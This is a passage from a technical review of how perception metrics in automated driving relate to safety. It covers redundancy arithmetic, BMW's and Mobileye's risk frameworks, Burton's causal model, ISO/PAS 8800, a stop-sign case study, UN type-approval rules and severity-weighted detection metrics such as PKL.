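Multiplying two MTBFs in hours is valid only if situations in which a miss would cause a crash arise once an hour, an assumption Weast does not state. At that frequency, a channel with an MTBF of 10⁴ hours misses one in 10,000 of these situations, both channels together miss one in 10⁸, and the combined MTBF is 10⁸ hours. If the situations arise only once every 50 hours, the same MTBF means that each channel misses one in 200. Both then miss one in 40,000, or one every 2 million hours, which is five times worse than the target even though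 the channels still fail independently in each situation. If the situations arise more than once an hour, the result is better than Weast's. The combined rate therefore cannot be calculated from the hourly figures alone.

The two-channel design also requires a vehicle that can drive on cameras alone, which Shashua acknowledges is much harder to build than one that merges all its sensors. He compares the two channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. The comparison leaves out conditions such as fog, which can impair both channels at once. Such shared causes of failure are the main threat to this approach.

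### BMW's failure budgets

Werling and colleagues also use redundancy to save test data, but they calculate with probabilities per encounter, which avoids the problem with hourly rates. Their framework starts from accident statistics. In their example, human drivers in comparable traffic have 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, and the automated system must stay below this rate by some margin. Engineers then divide the permitted risk among hazard scenarios. For a short-lived scenario, the injury rate is

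λ = λₛ × p_b × p_c × p_i,

where λₛ is how often the scenario arises per hour, p_b is the probability that the vehicle responds wrongly, p_c the probability that a collision follows, and p_i the probability that the collision injures somebody.

Some scenarios are so rare that the vehicle does not need to respond to them. A tree falling into the gap between the vehicle and the car ahead has an estimated rate of 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the vehicle never reacts and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, the risk is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which the engineers in the example accept.

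A partly blocked lane is more demanding. The car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated vehicle suddenly has this obstacle in front of it. In the example, this happens once every 50 hours, every failure to react ends in a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. If engineers allow 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for this scenario, the permitted probability of failure is

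p_b = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in 2 million encounters. This is the kind of pass mark that the eight metrics of 2018 lack.

### Estimating rare misses

Engineers would need about 2 million encounters without a failure to support a figure of one in 2 million by testing the complete vehicle. Werling and colleagues instead test each sensor separately and combine the sensors' outputs by voting, as in the earlier example with three sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians.

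The obvious estimate of a sensor's miss probability is the number of misses k divided by the number of encounters n. For the first sensor this gives zero, which is too optimistic, since 1,000 encounters cannot show that a sensor never fails. Werling and colleagues therefore use

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, in which probabilities can also express uncertainty. Before the test, every miss probability p between 0 and 1 counts as equally plausible. After k misses in n encounters, each p gets a weight proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so values that make the results more likely get more weight. The average of p under these weights is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the same as adding one imaginary miss and one imaginary detection to the record. It gives 1/2 without any data and 1/1002 after 1,000 encounters without a miss. For failures per hour, the framework uses a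 similar formula, (k + 1)/T, so 2,000 hours without a failure give a rate of 1/2,000 per hour.

The estimate is an average, not an upper limit. Under the same assumptions, after 1,000 encounters without a miss there is still about a 5% chance that the true miss probability is above 0.3%, three times the estimate.

The formula's estimates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002 give the two-out-of-three vote a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, the figure in the earlier example. Using k/n instead would give 2 × 10⁻⁶, less than a fifth of that, because the first sensor's estimated failure probability would be zero.

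If engineers treat the vehicle as a black box and record only whether it stops, they need about 91,000 stops without a failure to reach an estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ with the same formula. Werling and colleagues round this to 100,000. Testing the sensors separately takes 1,000 encounters, about a hundredth as many, but only because engineers assume that the sensors fail independently. With the black-box method, the same 1,000 encounters could give an estimate no lower than 1/1002.

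The framework uses the same miss counts for the partly blocked lane, this time from 1,000 re-enactments on a test track. The vote's failure probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 22 times the permitted 5 × 10⁻⁷. So three sensors that each miss at most two obstacles in 1,000 would exceed this limit even if their misses were fully independent.

### Simulating the remaining risk

A vote can succeed too late to prevent a collision. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and its three sensors detect an obstacle at distances of 40, 22 and 9 m. The vote succeeds at 22 m, when the second sensor detects the obstacle. If the vehicle takes half a second to react, it starts braking 13.7 m before the obstacle. At the framework's assumed deceleration of 7 m/s², it still hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h. A tally of detections and misses would record three detections and no failure.

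To include such cases, Werling and colleagues build a Bayesian network for each hazard scenario. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each to those it influences. For the blocked lane, the vehicle's speed and the obstacle's position and angle influence the distance at which each sensor detects it. The detection distances, the vehicle's speed and errors in its control determine the collision speed. The collision speed and the obstacle's mass then affect the risk of injury. Engineers can estimate the obstacle's position from customer vehicles, the detection distances from track tests and the injuries from accident research. Designed experiments help them decide which influences to include. The network can also represent some dependence between sensors, because a higher speed shortens all three detection distances.

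A computer then draws 100,000 random encounters from the network and averages the risk of injury. In the example, the probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios together. Complete failures of the vote can account for at most a fifth of this figure, so most of the risk must come from braking too late. The stated margin of error, about 20%, reflects only the limited number of simulated encounters, not the possibility that the model leaves out an important cause of failure.

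The simulation can also help developers find a fix, which weakens the attribute view's objection that a failure rate reveals only that a problem exists. The objection holds for a single figure covering a whole fleet, but in the blocked-lane example engineers can examine which simulated encounters cause the most harm. They find that speed matters far more than the accuracy of the vehicle's control, so they limit how much faster the vehicle may drive than the traffic in the next lane, since obstacles of this kind appear when that lane is congested. They reject a shorter delay before the sensors report an object, because it would cause more false braking, and a lower top speed, because customers could then use the system less often. The chosen limit leaves the perception network unchanged, so a developer working only on the network's robustness or completeness score would probably not have found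 it.

The simulated risk excludes software bugs and hardware faults. Werling and colleagues write that there is no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability, so they rely on the development rules of ISO 26262 to keep bugs rare enough. They also chose the numbers in their examples to explain the method and warn that this required some sacrifices in realism, so the results don't measure how safe BMW's actual system is. They report that the system is operating "within the expected norms" on the road, but they do not publish failure counts that would let others check this.

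### Rare failures that an average can hide

Mobileye no longer treats a high MTBF as enough. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call it "critical" but "not sufficient" to show that a system is safe. They point out that human accident figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and that society also expects drivers to avoid reckless behaviour even when it causes no accident. They therefore require the system to have an MTBF at least as good as that of human drivers and to avoid unreasonable risks. The MTBF requirement is much weaker than the thousandfold improvement that Shashua earlier called a must.

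The two requirements are the basis of Mobileye's safety-architecture paper, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and three colleagues. According to aeemobility's summary of the paper, *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, the provider must disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. In *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, Driving Vision News (2025) reports that Shashua counts failing to handle a baby lying on the road as an unreasonable risk and two tyres going flat at the same time as a reasonable one.

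The example of the baby shows why an average is not enough. Suppose a perception system always misses a baby on the road, and this situation arises once in a billion hours. This adds 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a twentieth of the rate that even the thousandfold target allows. The MTBF would hardly change, although a tester could easily reproduce the failure with a doll on a test track.

Redundancy does not help if all channels share a weakness, so Mobileye wants developers to find and remove repeatable failures one by one. It uses redundancy against rare, unpredictable errors. For a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, Mobileye uses a two-out-of-three vote. If each sensor errs with a small probability ε and the errors are independent, the vote errs with a probability of at most about 3ε², whether the error is a missed obstacle or a false one. But a vote may produce no majority when there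 are more than two options. In Mobileye's example, one system proposes turning left, another turning right and a third going straight on. Mobileye's alternative is to have a primary system plan the route, a guardian check the plan and a fallback stand ready. Werling and colleagues note that BMW's design is very similar.

Under BMW's risk formula alone, hitting the baby and hitting the falling tree would both be acceptable if they were rare enough. Under Mobileye's second requirement, a developer has to justify accepting one and not the other, for example by arguing that a careful driver could have avoided hitting the baby but not the tree.

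## Third view: a metric counts only as evidence in a safety argument

A developer who accepts the risk from a falling tree but not the risk to a baby on the road has to justify that choice with more than a failure rate. The third view applies the same requirement to every perception metric. A score is evidence about safety only when somebody links it to a hazard, a threshold and a context. Suppose a network finds 98% of the pedestrians in a test set. Whether this is enough depends on what happens when it misses one, how many misses people will accept, and whether the test images resemble the roads where the vehicle will drive. The same score might be acceptable for a delivery robot at walking pace but dangerously low for a car on a country road.

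Engineers write these ties down in a safety argument, also called a safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "the vehicle rarely drives past a stop sign", which engineers divide into narrower claims until they can support each one with a test result or an analysis. On the third view, a robustness score or an MTBF can support one of these narrow claims, but neither is enough without the rest of the argument.

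### Burton's causal model

Simon Burton, a safety researcher then at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, worked out what the missing steps look like for a trained model. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts with a contract. For every input that satisfies certain assumptions, such as a clean lens, the output must satisfy certain guarantees, such as a box close enough to the pedestrian. Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so he replaces it with a probability:

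P(guarantees hold | assumptions hold) ≥ AC,

where AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest probability that people will tolerate. The probability depends on how often each input occurs in the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly, so engineers count violations in a test set and divide by the number of inputs tested. The result can mislead in the same way as an MTBF from a fleet that drives mostly by day.

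Burton therefore wants other evidence besides the count. He borrows the chain of faults, errors and failures from Avižienis and colleagues, and his four categories of evidence apply to different points in it:

- Direct measurement estimates the failure rate from tests of the whole machine-learning system.
- Tests of the network's weaknesses examine how its errors cluster, which conditions trigger them and how it copes with disturbed images.
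- Operation-time measures catch errors on the road, for instance by comparing the camera's object list with radar data. Their metric is diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous errors that they catch.
- Design-time measures reduce weaknesses in advance, through better training data, a different network or a narrower ODD.

The categories interact. If a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar comparison catches 90% of these misses, the two together miss one in 10,000. The developer can then set a looser requirement for the network, but only if the 90% rate also holds for the pedestrians this network tends to miss.

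Burton points out that the same number of errors can be harmless or deadly depending on how they are distributed. A tracker can filter out errors scattered over many frames, but consecutive errors are harder to catch. His criterion for pedestrian detection therefore requires the network to detect each pedestrian in the critical range often enough within any N consecutive images to avoid a collision. He also notes that later processing steps usually catch false positives more easily than false negatives. A developer may therefore prefer a network with more false alarms and fewer misses, but a combined score of precision and recall can hide this difference.

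The model has no criterion for how much evidence is enough. Burton asks developers to minimise the "leap of faith" from the collected evidence to the actual failure rate, but he gives no way to measure it. He also sets no values for N and the other limits in his pedestrian criterion. He criticises both research communities for similar omissions. Safety researchers have published argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence, and machine-learning researchers have improved individual metrics without showing that they lead to acceptable safety. He cites the RICC paper among earlier work on metrics, and he thanks its first author, Cheng, for help with his own.

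### How far to trust a measured score

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, tried to quantify part of the leap. They trained a network to classify German traffic signs and looked at signs for construction sites, where a motorway pilot would have to hand control back to the driver. The network recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98%.

They express this result in subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that keeps doubt separate from disbelief. With r successes and s failures, the three parts of an "opinion" are

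belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

For the construction signs this gives 0.975, 0.021 and 0.004. The 2 in each denominator has the same effect as the imaginary miss and detection that Werling and colleagues add to their sensor records, and it matters less as the test set grows. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the formulas to a cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, and the uncertainty falls to 0.0008. The paper then adds more uncertainty by hand, because even a large test set can be poor.

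Herd and Burton turn the opinion into a range of plausible values for the true recall and recommend using its lower end. They report a 95% range from 95.6% to 99.1%. Under their own formulas, however, that range contains about 99% of the probability, and the 95% range runs from 96.2% to 98.9%. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a summary on Fraunhofer IKS's website, gives a lower end of 96%, which fits the narrower range.

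Next, they reduce their trust in the recall figure to reflect other evidence. They multiply belief and disbelief by their trust in the measurement and move the remainder to uncertainty. A small calibration error lowers the cautious estimate from 95.6% to 94%. Gaps in the data lower it much more, to 91% if the dataset covers 99% of the specified combinations of conditions and to 70% if it covers 90%.

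The discount for gaps in the data makes sense, because a count from unrepresentative images may not hold elsewhere. The discount for calibration is harder to defend, because poor calibration would not change the fact that the network recognised 470 signs. The size of both discounts also comes from the chosen rule, not from comparison with results on the road. Herd and Burton concede that only empirical work can show how well their ranges capture the real statistical uncertainty. The 70% therefore indicates problems with the test set and does not predict how many signs the network will recognise.

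They also cover only a few metrics, all of them ratios. A full safety argument has to connect a label-quality check, a recall figure and a collision rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the metrics at different levels of such an argument as hard to compare and combine.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is an industry document centred on the safety argument. ISO explains in the introduction that the uses of AI in vehicles vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead gives principles for building an argument for each project. An annex lists typical machine-learning metrics, but developers have to choose the thresholds and defend them.

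Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists what the document requires in the main phases of development:

- For the AI component as a whole, developers must write a complete and consistent set of safety requirements. They must trace each one to a requirement on the vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. They must also report any conditions in which the component does not meet them.
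- For datasets, they must identify the properties that matter for safety, analyse which gaps could lead to a violated requirement, and trace every data requirement to a safety requirement.
- For testing, they must give every test case a pass/fail criterion, test components alone and together, and confirm that the requirements still hold once the AI system is part of the vehicle.

This view differs from RICC mainly in tracing each metric to a safety requirement. A scenario coverage score of 80% belongs in the safety argument only if a developer can name the requirement that the missing 20% might violate.

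In late 2026 the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 is still the published one, though ISO has listed it for revision since 10 February. Its planned successor, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, is to be a full International Standard containing general requirements. In early October it was at stage 20.00, the start of drafting. Work began on two DIN technical reports on 2 June. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* is directly about which metrics to use. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* is to provide worked examples, which manufacturers have to look for elsewhere for now.

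### The stop-sign case

Hawkins, of the University of York, wrote such an example for BSI, the British standards body. It follows one round of development of a neural network that detects road signs in camera images, with stop signs as the test case.

The chain begins with the vehicle. A safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which Hawkins leaves unstated. Dividing by the number of stop signs the vehicle will pass gives a permissible miss probability per sign. The network sees each sign in many frames, so engineers also decide how many detections the vehicle needs, and how far ahead, to stop comfortably. From these considerations Hawkins derives three safety requirements:

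1. The network must detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
2. Where there is no stop sign, the probability that it correctly reports none must be above 99% per frame.
3. It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The wording of the second requirement is ambiguous, and this is the reading that fits its purpose. The 80 metres depend on assumptions about speed and braking that Hawkins does not give. A vehicle that takes half a second to react and brakes gently at 3 m/s² can stop within 80 metres from about 74 km/h, so the network would need a longer detection range on a faster road.

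Hawkins then translates all three requirements into one that developers can use in training and testing, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Another requirement extends this to the conditions listed in a table.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
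| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

The table allows 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every one that can occur. The development team starts with about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign from German roads. It removes images of signs that are not used in Britain and finds too few images with heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. It trains many candidate networks, discards those that fail the requirements and picks one with a good balance between misses and false alarms. People outside the development team prepare the final test images.

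The last step tests the chosen network in fog, where the camera performs poorly. Engineers add artificial haze to the images and increase it until the mAP drops below 0.90. The network passes up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins says this step should show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but he reports no results for human drivers. He also doesn't say which haze level counts as "high" fog in the table. If it is 0.7, the network fails the requirement. He mentions that the requirement could then be renegotiated so that the vehicle drives only in fog up to a certain density.

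### Testing the translation with numbers

A network can meet the 95% requirement even if the vehicle fails to stop at one stop sign in 20. If the vehicle approaches each sign at 48 km/h (30 mph), it covers the last 80 metres in six seconds, and a camera running at ten frames a second captures 60 frames. For 600 signs that makes 36,000 frames, and the requirement allows the network to miss the sign in 1,800 of them. The table shows three ways the network could miss exactly 1,800 frames.

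| How the misses fall | Frames with a detection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Every sign missed in 3 scattered frames | 95% | The tracker bridges the gaps and the vehicle stops at all 600 signs |
| 40 signs missed in their first 45 frames | 95% | The vehicle sees 40 signs only from 20 metres away and has to brake hard |
| 30 signs missed in all 60 frames | 95% | The vehicle never sees 30 signs |

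If each frame were an independent draw with a 5% chance of a miss, ten misses in a row would have a probability of about 10⁻¹³, and the first pattern would be typical. But successive frames show the same sign behind the same branch in the same light, so a mixture of the three patterns is more realistic. Suppose a vehicle passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss at most one. A network with the third pattern misses five, although it meets the frame requirement. A requirement per sign, similar to Burton's criterion for sequences, would distinguish the patterns. For example, it could require that, for 99% of signs, the network detect the sign in at least five of ten consecutive frames before the vehicle is within 40 metres.

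The second safety requirement allows a false detection in 1% of the frames without a stop sign, which is six false detections a minute at ten frames a second and 18 at 30 frames a second. If these errors are independent, a filter that requires three detections in a row removes nearly all of them. A run of three false detections then begins about once in a million frames, or once every 28 hours at ten frames a second. If the errors come from advertising boards that look like stop signs, the filter is useless, because each board stays in view for about 60 frames. At ten frames a second, the requirement permits 360 false frames an hour, which amounts to six boards, and the vehicle may brake for all of them.

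The step from these requirements to an mAP of 0.90 is even weaker. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames, raises no false alarms, and gives no box in the remaining 10% has an average precision of 0.90. It therefore passes, although the vehicle-level analysis required detections in 95% of frames.

Whether a detector passes can also depend on how many test frames contain a sign. A detector that finds every sign with a precision of 0.9 at every cut-off also has an average precision of 0.90. If 100 of 10,000 test frames contain a stop sign, it produces about 11 false boxes in the 9,900 frames without one, or 0.1%, well within the second requirement. If 5,000 frames contain one, it produces about 556 false boxes in the other 5,000, or 11%, far outside the requirement.

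An IoU of at least 0.5 is enough to meet the position requirement for sideways errors, but may not be for errors in distance. For a sign 75 cm wide, it means that a box of the right size is off by at most 25 cm to the side, well within the 1.2 metres allowed. But if the vehicle estimates distance from the size of the box, a correctly centred box with an IoU of 0.5 can make a sign 80 metres away appear to be 113 metres away. Keeping the distance error within 1.2 metres would take an IoU of 0.97, which allows an error of only about a fifth of a pixel in the width of a sign 15 pixels wide. The vehicle could instead take the distance from a map or from lidar, but then the mAP would no longer provide the evidence for this requirement.

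Hawkins writes that developers must justify the mAP threshold against all three requirements, and that for position they must calculate real distances from the video. He names this step in his use case but does not carry it out. This still supports the third view, because a developer who only reported an mAP of 0.92 would have had no reason to notice the missing step. But the example also shows how easily a tidy argument can look complete when an unsupported number is carried through every step.

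### From a vehicle target to a component threshold

The other gap is at the top of the chain, where Hawkins assumes that a permissible number of missed signs already exists. Werling and colleagues raise this as a general objection to ISO/PAS 8800. In their view, the document presupposes that somebody has followed ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They argue that neither standard explains how to do this for vehicles that drive without an attentive driver. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown but is vague about the method, and it merely mentions simulation and sensitivity analysis, the statistical tools they consider essential.

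ISO's introduction largely confirms the first half of the objection. It places hazard and risk analysis outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 and refers to the other two standards and to ISO/TS 5083, a specification for the safety of automated driving systems. This division is sensible, since a risk target for a whole vehicle involves brakes and maps as well as networks, but it answers the objection only if the other documents cover what ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. ISO published TS 5083 in 2025 and already has a working draft of its replacement.

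In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, offer a more specific reply. They divide the acceptance criterion into targets for classes of scenario, then trace each hazard back through a tree of causes and assign every cause to one of those classes. The paper describes where the numbers should go but does not calculate any. Its example is a hands-off motorway assistant whose driver stays responsible, a type of system that Werling and colleagues exempt from their objection.

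The example shows why the tracing has to start from hazards. A perception component checks whether the road is suitable for hands-off driving. ISO 26262 analysis rates it "quality management", below level A, because the driver is supposed to be in control. If the component wrongly reports that the road is suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel when the vehicle needs steering. Under ISO 21448, this is a hazard that needs further analysis. A team that measured only components with a high safety rating would have missed it.

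The best reply to BMW's objection is probably BMW's own risk formula. Applied to the stop sign, with invented but plausible figures, it works as follows. The vehicle passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles at an average of 25 mph, which is 2.5 signs an hour. One missed sign in 100 leads to a collision, and one such collision in ten causes a severe injury. If engineers allow 10⁻⁷ severe injuries an hour for this hazard, the permissible probability of driving past a sign is

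10⁻⁷ / (2.5 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 4 × 10⁻⁵,

or one sign in 25,000. A network that misses 5% of signs completely exceeds this 1,250-fold.

The camera does not have to meet the target alone. Suppose the vehicle also has a map of stop signs that omits one in 100. If the map and the camera miss signs independently, the camera may miss one sign in 250 and the two together still meet the target. By the formula that BMW uses for rare misses, the camera would have to detect 248 signs without a miss to support that figure, compared with about 25,000 if there were no map. The assumption of independence is again the weak point, because if a branch hides a sign from the vehicle's camera, a map made from camera images may omit the same sign.

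The objection therefore shows that ISO/PAS 8800 is incomplete without a method of this kind, not that its approach is wrong. Werling and colleagues say their framework builds on the specification. The resulting threshold applies to signs rather than frames, which is another reason to doubt that a per-frame rate or an mAP is the right requirement to give the network's developers.

### What type approval requires

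In many countries an authority has to approve a vehicle model before its manufacturer can sell it. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted international rules for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, cover automation levels 3 to 5, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The technical regulation takes effect only through each country's own rule-making.

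The rules are based on the third view. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, present a safety case, test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and monitor vehicles after sale. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasts this approach with explicit performance metrics. A co-chair of the working group said the drafts rely less on strict tests and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations.

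The rules therefore seem to leave manufacturers to choose perception metrics and thresholds and to defend them. The draft regulation's overall standard is qualitative. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* reports that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers then have to establish how well such a driver would do, which was also the problem in the fog test. A guidance document due later in 2026 will explain what a safety case should contain and how to show that a simulation is credible. The draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs adds no new obligations, so the document is unlikely to impose a minimum recall.

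Much therefore depends on how critically assessors read the arguments. Chen and colleagues list known weaknesses of safety cases, including that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made and tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Assurance 2.0, a newer approach that Chen and colleagues build on, requires developers to include counterarguments, or "defeaters", in the case and either refute them or openly accept them as remaining risks. One defeater for the stop-sign case is that a detector can reach an average precision of 0.90 while missing the sign completely in a tenth of the frames. Hawkins's argument would need a response to it, such as a separate limit on complete misses.

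## Correctness: do detection scores predict safe driving?

A separate limit on complete misses would close one gap in the stop-sign case, but it would still treat all missed signs alike. Standard detection scores do this with every kind of object. Recall falls by the same amount whether a network misses a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane or a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course, as Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

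Researchers disagree about how well detection scores predict safe driving. Some have built metrics that weight each error by its possible consequences. Others have tested detectors in simulated vehicles and found that ordinary scores already predict driving performance fairly well.

### Weighting errors by severity

The simplest correction, in the RICC paper, uses a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a network mistakes one class of object for another. Cheng and colleagues weight each type of error by its severity and mark the weight with plus signs.

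| True class | Taken for a pedestrian | Taken for a vehicle | Taken for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | ++ | ++++ |
| Vehicle | + | correct | +++ |
| Background | + | + | correct |

"Background" means the network reports no object. Missing a pedestrian counts as the most serious error because pedestrians are unprotected. Mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle counts as less serious, presumably because the planner still receives an obstacle in the right place.

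The paper does not assign numbers to the plus signs. Suppose an engineer counts them, and three networks each misclassify 50 of 1,000 image regions. All three are 95% accurate, but their weighted scores differ (lower is better).

| Error | Weight | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian taken for background | 4 | 5 | 25 | 8 |
| Vehicle taken for background | 3 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
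| Pedestrian taken for vehicle | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Background taken for an object | 1 | 30 | 10 | 42 |
| Weighted score | | 90 | 155 | 74 |

Network B is clearly the worst, which its accuracy would have hidden. The order of networks A and C is less certain. Network C has the better score but overlooks more pedestrians, so network A would rank higher if the engineer considers overlooking a pedestrian more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm. The plus signs are not enough to decide the order, because they show which errors are worse but not by how much.

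The weights also depend only on the classes. A pedestrian standing behind the vehicle counts as much as one in front of it.

### Comparing plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, use a planner to work out which errors matter. Their metric takes four steps:

1. They train a neural network as a planner, using 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. The planner receives a map and the objects from the last two seconds. For a series of moments over the next four seconds or so, it estimates how likely the vehicle is to be in each 30 cm square around it.
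2. They run the planner with the ground-truth objects.
3. They run it again with the objects that the detector reports.
4. They measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ at each moment and add up the results.

The last step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the probability of a square given the ground truth and Q its probability given the detections, the divergence is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all squares. It is zero when the two plans agree. The metric is therefore called planning KL-divergence, or PKL.

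In a simplified case with only two possible positions, a planner given the ground truth assigns a probability of 0.9 to driving on and 0.1 to stopping. A false obstacle in the lane changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15. A false parked car at the kerb would count the same towards precision, as one false positive, but it changes the probabilities only to 0.88 and 0.12, for a divergence of about 0.002.

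When Philion and colleagues applied PKL to a leading detector of the time, the worst error they found was a false object directly ahead, which made it look as if the truck in front was reversing. False pedestrians beside a vehicle waiting at a traffic light hardly affected the score. They note that such errors could matter to a robotaxi, which has to find people on the pavement.

They also asked online workers to compare pairs of detection results on which PKL disagreed with the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Half of the NDS is mAP and the other half covers errors in properties such as position, size, heading and speed. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time. This is modest support for PKL, because some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, and an error that looks dangerous to a layperson does not always cause a crash.

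The size of a change in plan is also a poor measure of harm in some situations. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, describe a vehicle that makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that does not exist, which changes the plan a lot but does little harm. In another of their examples, an error shifts the path only slightly, but the vehicle hits a real cone.

Li and Yang, who work for the self-driving company QCraft, therefore compare the values that a planner assigns to its options. In their simplest example, a vehicle can drive on or brake hard, and the planner deducts 10 points for hitting a cone and 5 for braking hard. The cone is beside the vehicle's path, so driving on is 5 points better than braking. The perception system wrongly places the cone in the path, which makes driving on 5 points worse than braking, a shift of 10 points. The metric can detect such a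 shift even when the plan stays the same, for instance when a vehicle continues straight on between two falsely detected cones.

Li and Yang found that further training can improve a detector's standard score without improving its value to the planner. Over 15 rounds of training, their detector's NDS tended to rise, but neither planner-based score improved significantly after the seventh. They suggest that stopping earlier might have been better for driving. In their own comparison with human judgement, ten drivers looked at pairs of scenes on which the metrics disagreed. The drivers sided with their metric over NDS in 82% of cases and over PKL in 61%.

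### Estimating the possible collision

Other metrics skip the planner and estimate the collision that a missed object could cause. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example. The paper was first presented at a conference in 2020, the same year as PKL, and posted online in December 2025.

They start with ordinary scores for detection and tracking and apply stricter standards to nearby objects. For each missed object, they project its movement and the vehicle's over the time the vehicle needs to brake, plus 10%. If the two would come closer than the safe distance in Mobileye's RSS rules, they estimate the impact speed and the likely injuries. They then multiply the score by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for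 a probable death. Only the worst case in each frame counts. Another factor lowers the score when the system takes too long to detect an object that has come within the safe distance.

In one street scene, a detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall 56%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist who would probably die in a collision, so the safety score is 0. The scene is partly artificial, because Volk and colleagues raised the recorded speeds until a collision would have occurred.

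Their metric can also rank detectors differently from mAP. On recorded drives from the public KITTI dataset, Faster R-CNN has a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). In a simulated motorway scenario with three detectors, the one with the lowest mAP has the highest safety score. Volk and colleagues attribute this to the relevance of the objects it found. They did not test which ranking better predicts collisions.

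A later metric from the same university group also covers lane detection. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, argue that errors about objects and lanes can make each other worse. An undetected car in the next lane is more dangerous if the network also misplaces the lane boundary and the vehicle drifts towards the car. They calculate the score as follows:

1. Each object receives a criticality between 0 and 1. For an object that will collide with the vehicle in t seconds, it is 1/(1 + e^(3(t − 2.5))). This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at two and a half and 0.01 at four. Similar formulas cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind.
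2. Each object also receives a severity, based on accident statistics. For a pedestrian, this depends on the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's age. At 50 km/h and age 40, the chance of death or serious injury is about 80%, which the metric converts to a severity of 0.64.
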